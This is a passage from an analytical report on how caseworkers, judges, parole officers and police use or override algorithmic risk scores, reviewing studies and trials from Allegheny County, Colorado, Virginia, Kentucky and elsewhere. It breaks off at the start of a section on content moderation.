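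Some screeners tried to work out what affects the score by changing the data slightly and running the tool again. This is a sensible way to learn about a model, but a screener who learns which entries raise the score could also push a report over a threshold, deliberately or not. The county should therefore log every run as well as the final score.

Screeners made up for the tool's limits by using the details of the allegations to build an account of what was happening in the family and why. They then decided whether to rely on the score. The 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues similarly found that screeners' decisions followed their own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they followed the score.

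Screeners also judge something different from what the score predicts. Staff told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they focus mainly on the child's age and the allegation to judge whether the child is safe, whereas the score predicts risk over the next two years. A screener who overrides a score therefore doesn't necessarily think it is wrong. She may believe a high score and still have a good reason not to investigate, perhaps because a caseworker visited the family last week.

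Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to agree with the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback about the tool. These accounts weaken the evidence that screeners made few corrections to high scores because they agreed with them. The county plans to add training on how the model works and to tell screeners when their overrides tend to improve decisions and when they tend to make them worse. Telling screeners about their overrides could help a great deal, since they don't normally learn what happened to the families they assessed.

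### Racial disparities

About half of the reports in the category the tool affects involve a Black child, although 13.5 percent of the county's population is Black. Researchers have studied whether the tool widened or narrowed the racial gap in what happens after a report, and their answers depend on the period and reports they examined.

| Study and outcome | Gap before the tool | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
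| Fogliato and colleagues: investigations, to December 2017 | 9 points | 9 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues: investigations, to September 2019 | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues: investigations of reports scoring 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues: removals within three months | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |

Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the high-risk default, which leaves less room for individual judgement. The gap stayed narrower among the highest-scoring reports, but across all reports it narrowed sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again. The estimate for removals is less certain and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

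The two studies conflict less than the table suggests. Fogliato and colleagues also estimated a smaller racial gap for reports whose scores called for a flag, but their data were too limited to rule out chance.

To check whether the gap had narrowed because staff were overlooking children in danger, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that staff declined to investigate and that were followed by a removal within six months. These fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of reports about White children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of reports about Black children. The larger proportional fall for White children suggests that the gap narrowed partly because staff investigated more high-risk White families. Among the highest-scoring reports, investigations that led to no removal became more common, which is a drawback if those visits brought the families no help.

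The official evaluations provide weaker evidence than their headline results suggest. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if further action followed. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, this evaluation covered 17 months after the launch and had limited power to detect effects, but suggested that accuracy had improved, particularly for White children. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that the tool and related policy changes closed 32 percent of the racial gap in investigations and 100 percent of the gap in removals. Neither result was statistically significant, and the period after the launch included the first year of the pandemic. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, and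 Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to similar scores in other counties, which avoided such complications.

The software fault also complicates comparisons between groups. Cheng and Chouldechova found that during the fault, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child with the same displayed score. White families were more likely to have scores that were too high, and the difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for these errors. Without that adjustment, the difference would look like bias by the screeners. An auditor who compares groups at the same score should first check that the score is equally accurate for both.

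Fogliato and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the software had made the decisions alone. It would have selected 66 percent of reports involving Black children for investigation and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 points, compared with 9 points when screeners decided with its help. Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Rittenhouse and colleagues call that exercise "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people. The comparison still helps anyone deciding how much freedom to give reviewers, because making overrides harder would bring decisions closer to the software's.

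Some of these researchers have a stake in the tool. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein built it under contract to the county, co-wrote Allegheny County's technical report on its second version, and disclose that they still work with the county on other projects. That disclosure doesn't cover Rittenhouse. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince evaluated the tool under a county contract, and Chouldechova wrote the 2018 study with Vaithianathan and others. These ties don't make the results wrong, but the most favourable findings on race come from a paper that two of the tool's builders co-wrote. The estimate of how much of the racial gap in investigations the tool closed among the highest-risk reports also fell, from 83 percent in a 2023 draft that the county still cited in 2024 to 65 percent in the published version.

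### Objections and the county's replies

An Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website raised the concern that the tool could harden racial disparities. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, defended it, saying that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". The department also says that before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and turned down a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The comparison defines risk by the tool's own scores, so it can't prove that the screeners were wrong.

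*Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises an American Civil Liberties Union analysis which found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. The county's 2024 summary responds to the finding about race with evidence that the gap has narrowed, but it doesn't discuss disability.

A related objection is that the tool penalises families for having sought public help, because people who use more services leave more records. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by comparing neighbourhoods, which are only a rough guide to how much a particular family has used public services. Following the score alone would have meant investigating 65 percent of reports from poorer areas and 54 percent of the rest. Staff using the tool investigated 58 and 57 percent, a gap of 1 point, compared with 5 points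 before the tool was introduced. The concern about the score seems justified, but screeners' decisions largely removed the difference.

Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups in 2022 with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Most responses were negative. Participants worried that such tools would extend surveillance of families and repeat existing racism, and some said the county would do more good by giving the money to families. The department replies that the participants hadn't seen the evidence on racial gaps and that some of their complaints concerned child welfare as a whole. That fairly answers the claim that the tool worsens racial disparities, but it doesn't answer the argument about money. The evaluations compare screeners with and without the tool, and don't include a group of families who received the money instead.

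## Testing child-protection scores in randomised trials

Researchers have run randomised trials of scores like Allegheny County's in three other counties. In two Colorado counties, teams used the score when deciding whether to investigate a report. In Northampton County, supervisors used it when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. The trials had mixed results on whether people act on a high score. In the only trial with results from hospital records, people did not act on high scores, but children still seem to have benefited.

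### Fewer injuries, but no more investigations of high scorers

Grimon and Mills ran their trial for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, three or four teams, most with four to six members, met to go through new reports. Someone read the allegation aloud. For a random group of families, a team member, usually the supervisor, then looked up a score from 1 to 20. For the other families, the same screen showed no score. Either way, the team talked until it reached a unanimous decision.

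Like Allegheny County's, the score ranked children by their chance of removal from home within two years. It drew mainly on the family's past child-protection records and did not use the new allegation. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes record it in 73 percent of the cases where one was available, so they looked at it in at least that many. The screen also showed the probability of removal for each rank, which was less than 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a 15 and 48 percent for a 20. Teams seem to have discussed only the rank, which doesn't show that the risk rises far more between 15 and 20 than between 1 and 15.

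The trial covered 4,681 children. In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about three fewer visits per 100 children. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a tenth of the gap on that index between children placed in foster care and other children. But teams with the score investigated about the same share of children as teams without it, roughly 30 percent, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

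The January 2025 draft reported a 29 percent fall in injuries. It counted only the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, so that each had at least eight months of later hospital records. Grimon and Mills had not planned this restriction before the trial, and the newer version counts all 4,681 children. Its 21 percent figure is safer because it doesn't depend on that restriction. It may be a little low because some of the added children had only a few months of records, and because the county gave teams scores for every family once the trial ended.

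The fall in injuries has a p-value of 0.068, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 44 percent to a rise of about 2 percent, so chance could still explain it. The p-value for the combined index is 0.046. Grimon and Mills named their main hospital outcomes in advance but not how they would combine them, although most other ways of combining them give similar results. Less urgent hospital visits did not fall, which makes it less likely that families were simply avoiding hospitals.

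The effect looks largest for the worst outcomes. Two-thirds fewer children ended up in the worst 1 percent of the index, which Grimon and Mills interpret as about 20 fewer maltreated children. At $62,500 in public costs per child, that would save $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 to build and run the tool for two years. But the calculation depends on very few cases, because the worst 1 percent contains only about 47 children.

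Two problems with the data are also reasons for caution. The tool's developers ran the randomisation and made software errors that overwrote the assignments of 238 children and moved 80 others into the group with scores. The researchers dropped the 238. Under the extreme assumption that the other 80 came to no measured harm, the p-value for the index rises to 0.10. The second problem is that an earlier draft reported that teams with the score became less likely to investigate high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills traced this to 544 children whose reports went to overflow teams that didn't use the tool, and now leave those children out. Excluding them is reasonable, but Grimon and Mills decided to do so after seeing the odd result.

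### How a score could help without raising the investigation rate

A team can investigate the same number of children with a score as without it, but choose different children. Suppose 100 children each have a risk score of 20, and 20 of these children are in danger. The team investigates 40 of the 100 whether or not it sees the score. Those 40 include 10 of the children in danger when the team doesn't see the score, and 15 when it does. An auditor who checked only how closely decisions followed the score would conclude that the team had ignored it.

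Something like this seems to have happened in Colorado. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. The most likely reason is that teams with the score passed over fewer children in danger, since most of these families got no visit as a result of the report. Among children whom teams did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11 percent when the team had the score and 6 percent when it did not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so they probably didn't find more injuries just by looking harder.

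Hospital records from before the report fit the same explanation. Among high-scoring children, those whom teams investigated without the score had a lower index of recent hospital visits than those they didn't investigate. This mismatch disappeared when teams had the score, even though they couldn't see medical records.

Grimon and Mills think the score spared teams some of the work of piecing together a long family history, which left more attention for information the score did not contain, especially the new allegation. They express the idea in a simple model. A team forms an impression of a child's risk, which equals the true risk plus random noise, and combines it with the average risk:

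estimate = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × impression

γ = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

If true risk and noise have equal variance, γ is 0.5, so a child who seems 2 points riskier than average gets an estimate 1 point above average. If having the score halves the variance of the noise, γ rises to 0.67, the estimate rises to 1.33 points above average, and the average squared error falls by a third. The score improves the estimate only by making the team's own impression more reliable, and never enters it as a number. The model assumes this effect, so evidence for it has to come from what the teams did.

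Their discussion notes give modest support. With the score, 63 percent of notes mentioned siblings or custody, compared with 59 percent without it (p = 0.059), and 69 percent used words about time or urgency, compared with 65 percent (p = 0.039). Both word lists are ambiguous. The time list includes "new" and "current", which suggest attention to the latest allegation, but also "prior" and "previous", which a team would use when discussing the history behind the score. The tool displays a score for every child in the household, so a note-taker might mention siblings only to record which score belonged to which child. The trial's entry on the AEA RCT Registry, where economists file their plans in advance, gave a different measure of attention: the number of characters typed about different aspects of a case. That measure is cruder, but it leaves researchers less room to choose which words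 to count afterwards.

Difficult cases provide better evidence that the score freed attention, since there is little to overlook in a simple case. In about half of the cases, the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark. Harm was about 0.10 standard deviations lower with the score in those cases, and no lower in the rest. Grimon and Mills found a similar pattern for discussions of 15 minutes or more and for children with a recent hospital visit. But even without the score, children in the difficult cases came to more harm than children in the rest, so almost any improvement in decisions would have been easiest to detect in the difficult cases.

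The score does not seem to have saved teams much time. Discussions averaged about 20 minutes and were a minute shorter with the score, a difference that chance could explain. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing a number, whatever its value, reminded teams to think about family history. In about 11 percent of the cases assigned a score, teams tried to look it up and found none, and harm did not fall in those cases. This suggests that the reminder alone was not enough, but there were too few such cases to exclude a benefit as large as the main estimate. A more direct test would be a trial that gave some teams a short summary of the family's history with no number.

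Teams also appear to have followed the score for Black children with low scores. When children had below-median scores, teams without access to the score were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With access, almost all of that gap disappeared. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the change is smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers add hospital records of race. If the result holds, part of the score's influence came from teams seeing low scores and deciding not to investigate.

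### Whether the score would have done better alone

If the score predicts harm and teams' decisions did not move towards it, the county might have protected more children by deciding by the score alone. The trial did not test this, because state law requires teams to investigate some allegations and bars them from investigating others, whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the result from children whose teams had no score. They ranked these children by the scores the children would have had and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30 percent, which gave four kinds of case.

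| | Score alone would investigate | Score alone would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without an investigation |
| Team did not investigate | Try a range of values for how much an investigation would have helped | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the score. It treats dropping those investigations as harmless, even though some of the families had a serious new allegation along with a low score. Children still did slightly better when teams decided with the score, unless an investigation reduces harm by at least one standard deviation. That would be twice the gap between children in foster care and other children, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

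The difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that people with the score do better than the score alone. The generous assumption makes that more plausible than the small difference suggests. The estimate also assumes that an investigation has the same effect on every child whom only the score would have picked, and that the number of investigations stays the same.

The result also comes from comparing people with one deliberately narrow score. The county left current concerns out of the model, partly so that staff would know what they had to add. Teams could therefore use details of the allegation that the model lacked, and the result is weak evidence of how they would compare with a model that included them.

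A county could also keep its teams but require them to investigate children with the highest scores, a stricter version of Allegheny County's default. When teams could not see the score, children who scored 20 but were not investigated had later harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the figure was only about 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference). So a mandatory rule might have caught many children in danger when teams worked without the score, but far fewer once they could see it. Using the score alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to their children.

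### Looking at the score after reaching a decision

Staff decisions in Douglas County, also in Colorado, seemed to have plenty of room for improvement. The Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), which built the scores for both Colorado trials, found from the county's past reports that staff had left a large share of the highest-scoring children uninvestigated and had investigated a large share of the lowest-scoring ones.

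Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a trial there that randomised which teams could see the score on a given day. The effects were modest. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) presents suggestive evidence that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. All the reports a team discussed on one day fell into the same group and so were not fully independent, which limited the trial's statistical power. A family reported twice could have its score shown the first time but not the second, which makes it hard to attribute any later benefit to the score. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by keeping each family in the same group throughout.

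Recordings of the Douglas County meetings help to explain why the effect was so small. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county team had the score for some of these reports, but opened it only after going through the family's history, reading the report and reaching an initial decision. Some members made a game of guessing the score before they saw it.

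When the score matched their decision, caseworkers accepted it without question. One called scores near the middle of the scale "useless" because they supported neither decision. When the score didn't match, the team usually explained the difference away. One team turned down a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the county had already investigated them. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions in all the transcripts that changed because of the score, both towards investigating, after scores of 16 and 20.

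Many of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The score didn't reflect the latest allegation, so a caseworker who had just read about a new injury had good reason to discount a low score. But the allegation was also missing when the score matched their own judgement, and they didn't object then. They also misunderstood what went into the score. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise it, although the model didn't use such records. All of them had attended a three-hour training session, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

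### What a team adds

In both changed decisions, one team member spoke up after seeing the score. One said that a child's cuts kept them "on the fence" about dropping the case. The other, looking at a score of 20, said "I don't feel comfortable" and wanted somebody to talk to the family. When a team decides by consensus, one uneasy member can be enough to reopen a case, whereas a screener working alone would have to question her own judgment. But a team can also think of more reasons to dismiss a score than one person would.

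Neither Colorado trial compared teams with individuals. Grimon and Mills checked whether the score helped more on days when teams were larger. The estimated benefits were larger on those days, but the differences are too uncertain to rely on, and the county did not set team sizes at random. They also found that some gaps between disadvantaged children and others shrank more when teams were larger. This evidence only weakly supports adding people to a review stage, especially since students working in pairs in the cockpit experiments followed about as many wrong prompts as students working alone.

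### Following high scores in Northampton County

Baron and colleagues ran a trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and for a random group of cases they received a risk score along with the usual records. With the score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, and little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

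More foster care is a benefit only if the children needed it. The fall in later reports is better evidence that children were safer, but the placements may have caused part of that fall, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported.

The two most favourable trials also differ in which results support the scores. Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries with the score but no clear change in foster placements. They also found about 5 percent fewer later reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Baron and colleagues found changes in both placements and later reports, so an agency can't treat either trial as a replication of the other.

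### Why high scores changed decisions in one place and not another

| Trial | Who saw the score, and when | What happened to high-scoring cases | What happened to children later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | A team, before discussing whether to investigate | No more investigations | Fewer injury visits, and no clear change in later reports |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | A team, after an initial decision on whether to investigate | Slightly more investigations | No hospital data |
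| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors, when choosing cases for closer scrutiny | More foster care and services | Fewer later reports |

Douglas County's teams rarely changed their minds, perhaps because they saw the score only after reaching a decision they could defend. Timing can't explain the result in the larger Colorado county, where teams saw the score before their discussion and still did not investigate more high-scoring cases.

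The kind of decision is a more convincing explanation. A Colorado team has to judge whether an allegation meets the legal standard for an investigation, and the score doesn't take the allegation into account. A family with a very troubled history may score 20 even when the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The family's history is more relevant to a supervisor deciding how closely to watch a case or what help to offer, so a high score gives the supervisor a better reason to act. No trial has tested this explanation. Northampton County also had different staff, different procedures and perhaps a different score, and it may have mattered that supervisors used the score there instead of screening teams.

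A fourth study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), offers some support. It used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 from a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, screening teams could see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. It compared how decisions changed in the two sessions. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-scoring reports and to choose the less intrusive type of investigation more often. It had no effect on high-scoring reports. A low score can reassure a team that is unsure about a weak allegation, but such an allegation doesn't meet the legal standard just because its score is high.

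That comparison was not randomised, and Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado and Allegheny scores. The effects were also small and faded over time. Grimon and Mills saw no clear sign that teams learned from the score as their trial went on, but 17 months may be too short to show what happens once a score becomes routine.

One promising trial supports the idea that a score can help even when reviewers don't follow it, but evidence from Douglas County is a reason not to assume this happens elsewhere. Teams there also mostly kept their decisions, but the transcripts show them explaining the score away rather than reconsidering the case. A manager couldn't distinguish these two situations from investigation rates alone. She could do so by withholding the score in a random share of cases, then following up the families in both groups whom reviewers chose not to investigate. If fewer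 of those families turn out to need help when reviewers had the score, it is improving their choices, even if they investigate no more high-scoring families than before.

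## Letting courts and police override a score

The Colorado teams, who used a score, may have protected children better than decisions based on the score alone would have. Few bail judges seem to improve on an algorithm in this way. In the large American city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Swapping one defendant for another

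The city's judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk that a released defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Angelova and colleagues count either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. For each defendant, judges get a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. A 6 on the new-crime score produces a recommendation to detain, which judges can override for any reason.

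The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. In every 1,000 cases, the algorithm would have detained about 160 people. Judges released 54 percent of those, or about 86, and detained 12 percent of the other 840, or about 101. These two groups are nearly the same size, so overrides mostly changed who was jailed, not how many. Such swaps prevent misconduct only if the people judges detain against the algorithm's advice are riskier than those they release against it.

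Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than those they released in line with it. The researchers couldn't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they estimated a misconduct rate from the results of more lenient judges, who saw similar defendants.

The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent. On average, judges' choices raised it by 2.4 percentage points compared with letting the algorithm pick the same number of people to release. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error of about 12 points. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random, with a margin of error of 28 points. The main result was similar for violent crimes alone, so it doesn't seem to reflect judges tolerating missed court dates to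 prevent violence.

The researchers also estimate that if judges had released everyone, 14.7 percent would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among the people judges actually released. This would mean that judges tended to jail the safer defendants, but the estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

### What the better judges do differently

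Judges have little chance to learn anything beyond the algorithm's inputs. They usually decide from the report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes, and they rarely ask the defendant anything. The Colorado teams, by contrast, had a new allegation that wasn't included in their score, and about 20 minutes to discuss it. The judges' report does contain some facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges.

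Good judges seem to differ from bad ones in how they use those extra facts. Angelova and colleagues couldn't identify the best 10 percent with confidence, so they compared judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs, such as past arrests, in much the same way. The researchers then built a model to predict each group's usual decisions from those inputs. The stronger judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges would have prevented more misconduct by following theirs consistently than they did by making exceptions.

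Weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts risk well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that predicts misconduct. When 28 of the judges answered a survey about setting money bail, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

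The stronger judges also ordered supervision 13 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol conditions 9 points more often, while the weaker ones relied more on money bail. Supervision and treatment may prevent misconduct, so some of the stronger judges' advantage could come from helping defendants rather than from better predicting whom to release.

News of a serious crime made judges harsher towards unrelated defendants. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a crime such as murder or rape, judges' release rates in other cases fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. Misconduct did not measurably fall. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The overall drop came mainly from the weaker judges, though the difference between weaker and stronger judges could just about be due to chance.

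Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict judges' performance, so a court would struggle to pick good judges from their CVs. Former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges, but this could be chance because the researchers tested several characteristics. Past results were a better guide, since judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second.

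### When the judge has another aim

The city's bail judges have only one legal aim, so a less accurate prediction makes for a worse decision. At sentencing, judges may also consider how much punishment a person deserves. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines Virginia, which added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people convicted of nonviolent felonies who scored below a cutoff.

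The recommendation affected judges' decisions. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

Judges also overrode the score for young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. An audit that looked only at reoffending would count many of these overrides as mistakes, even though the judges may have understood the risk and decided that an 18-year-old deserved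 another chance.

Overall, the scores did not change the share of nonviolent offenders whom judges locked up, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety. One reason is that judges were lenient towards young offenders, and another may be that reoffending is hard to predict. Even a model the researchers built explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

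The scores didn't measurably change racial gaps statewide, but the gaps grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

Virginia's judges used the scores less over the years. Kentucky's bail judges did too, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson cited in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024). Their use of scores rose sharply, then fell equally sharply as administrators' support for the tool waned. A manager who measures reliance only in the first few months may therefore overestimate how much reviewers will use a score later.

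### Blame, paperwork and feedback

Kentucky also provides a rare chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. In early 2011, a court officer phoned a judge about each arrested person and could mention whether an algorithm rated that person low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from people at low or moderate risk, but the algorithm stayed the same.

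In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases to compare low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. After the law took effect, judges waived money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants about 50 percent more often. Part of that rise came from the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the high-risk cutoff.

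The recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant. Albright argues that it influenced them by protecting them from blame, since if a released person committed a crime, the judge could point out that the state had recommended release. The results fit this explanation, but judges may also have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. Paperwork probably mattered little, since a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", over the phone.

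Judges still often overrode the recommendation against money bail. Only 32 percent of all defendants avoided money bail before the law. A 50 percent rise from there would mean that judges still required it in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. In slides on the study, Albright adds that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

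A wrong recommendation can also influence judges. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used calculation mistakes in sentencing guidelines to show that recommendations that were too high or too low changed people's sentences.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts in 2022 and 2023, and several described using scores as cover. One admitted using the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave their own view of the case. A judge's public reference to a score is therefore poor evidence that it influenced the decision. One judge did say, though, that he went straight to the number when he had no time to read the file.

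Some of the overrides in these courts rested on facts that someone else could check. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. She also detained a man with a low score because he had used a high-capacity magazine, which the score didn't include. Esthappan's interviews and observations can't show whether either decision was right.

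Fear of blame usually pushes judges towards detention. If a judge releases someone who then hurts another person, the mistake may be in the newspaper the next day, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have done no harm. A low score offsets some of this pressure, and a high one adds to it. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment.

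Virginia designed its risk score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for those at high risk, yet sentences for sex offenders fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have made judges feel safer about being lenient.

Like newspaper readers, judges usually hear about the released defendants who got into trouble, but not about the jailed defendants who would have stayed out of it. Angelova and colleagues propose regularly telling judges the characteristics of released defendants who committed misconduct. These reports should also cover released defendants who did well, or they could make judges harsher without making them more accurate.

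### Parole officers and police

Parole officers in Georgia can override a score that sets how closely they supervise someone. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) looked at 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff between supervision levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the score recommended, the re-arrest rate within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than when they followed the score. When they chose lighter supervision, there was no clear difference.

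This is weak evidence that officers' discretion helps. The people whom officers supervised more strictly were older and had fewer past felony arrests, so they may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. Assamidanov and Powell describe the assignment of officers as random, but their main analysis simply compares people whose scores officers overrode with people whose scores they followed. Even if stricter supervision did prevent arrests, it might have worked just as well for people the officers didn't choose. Powell also works for the state agency that supplied the data.

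Spanish police use VioGén, an Interior Ministry system, to assess a woman's risk of violence by a partner or former partner. The system calculates a risk level from an officer's answers to a questionnaire, and that level determines how much protection she receives. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that they accepted the system's risk level about 95 percent of the time.

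That figure may reflect deference, but it could also be high for other reasons. Officers fill in the questionnaire, so the score already includes some of their judgement. They also cannot lower a level they think is too high, so the figure counts them as agreeing with it.

Letting officers raise a risk rating but not lower it makes sense if a missed danger is much worse than unnecessary protection. But it can't help a woman whose rating is too low if the officer also underestimates her danger. VioGén 2, which replaced the system in 2025, dropped the lowest of the five risk levels, so every woman is now rated at least low risk, whether or not an officer questions the rating.

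Under a new Louisiana law, a risk score can make a prisoner ineligible for parole, and the parole board cannot override it. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* (2025) describes Calvin Alexander, who was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges when his score ruled him out. He had learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. The board could no longer consider whether his near-blindness made him less of a risk. A strict rule like this leaves nobody able to correct an obvious mistake, though one case doesn't show that the board would make better decisions overall.

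### A test before changing reviewers' discretion

A manager should first decide what reviewers are allowed to consider. If the law lets them be lenient with young people, they need room to do so even when it makes their predictions look worse. The manager can then test the remaining overrides by asking whether they prevent more harm than they cause:

harm added by overrides = (people released against the score × their rate of harm) − (people detained against the score × the rate they would have had if released)

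Suppose judges release 80 people whom the score would detain, and 25 percent of them commit misconduct, causing 20 incidents. The judges also detain 80 people whom the score would release. If 10 percent of those would have committed misconduct, detaining them prevents eight incidents. The overrides therefore add 12 incidents without reducing the number of people in jail. They would avoid adding incidents only if the people detained were at least as risky as the people released. If the two groups differ in size, the manager should compare the judges' decisions with the score's at the same overall release rate.

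The rate for detained people is hard to estimate. A large court can estimate it from the outcomes of people released by its more lenient judges, and some smaller services can decide borderline cases at random. Neither method suits a police force deciding how to protect women from violent partners. The force could instead ask a second officer to investigate a sample of cases, including both changed and unchanged scores, without knowing what the first officer decided.

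Even with about 610 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues found most results for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. It is more practical to compare kinds of override, such as those that cite a specific fact the score leaves out and those that give only a general reason like "flight risk".

If overrides based on facts the model lacks reduce harm, the manager should make them easy and consider adding those facts to the model. If overrides with only a general reason increase harm, she can require a second person to approve them. Unless one kind of mistake is clearly worse, this requirement should apply to both harsh and lenient overrides, because reviewers will tend to choose the decision that takes less effort to defend. Even if most overrides don't reduce harm, reviewers need a quick way to correct factual errors, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else.

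## Reviewing content that a classifier has flagged

Content moderators at a large online platform see only a small share of what people post. A classifier, which is software that scores each post for signs that it breaks the rules, usually selects these posts. Much of the score's effect therefore comes before a moderator reviews anything. A bail judge, by contrast, decides about every defendant who comes to court, including those with the lowest scores.

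### What moderators never see

A common arrangement uses two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper one, moderators review those between the two, and the rest stay up unless a user reports them. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes systems of this kind, in which moderators get the uncertain cases and can overrule the software. The table shows how this might work on an invented platform with a million posts a day, 10,000 of which break the rules.

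| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rules | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 3,000 | 2,900 | Software removes them |
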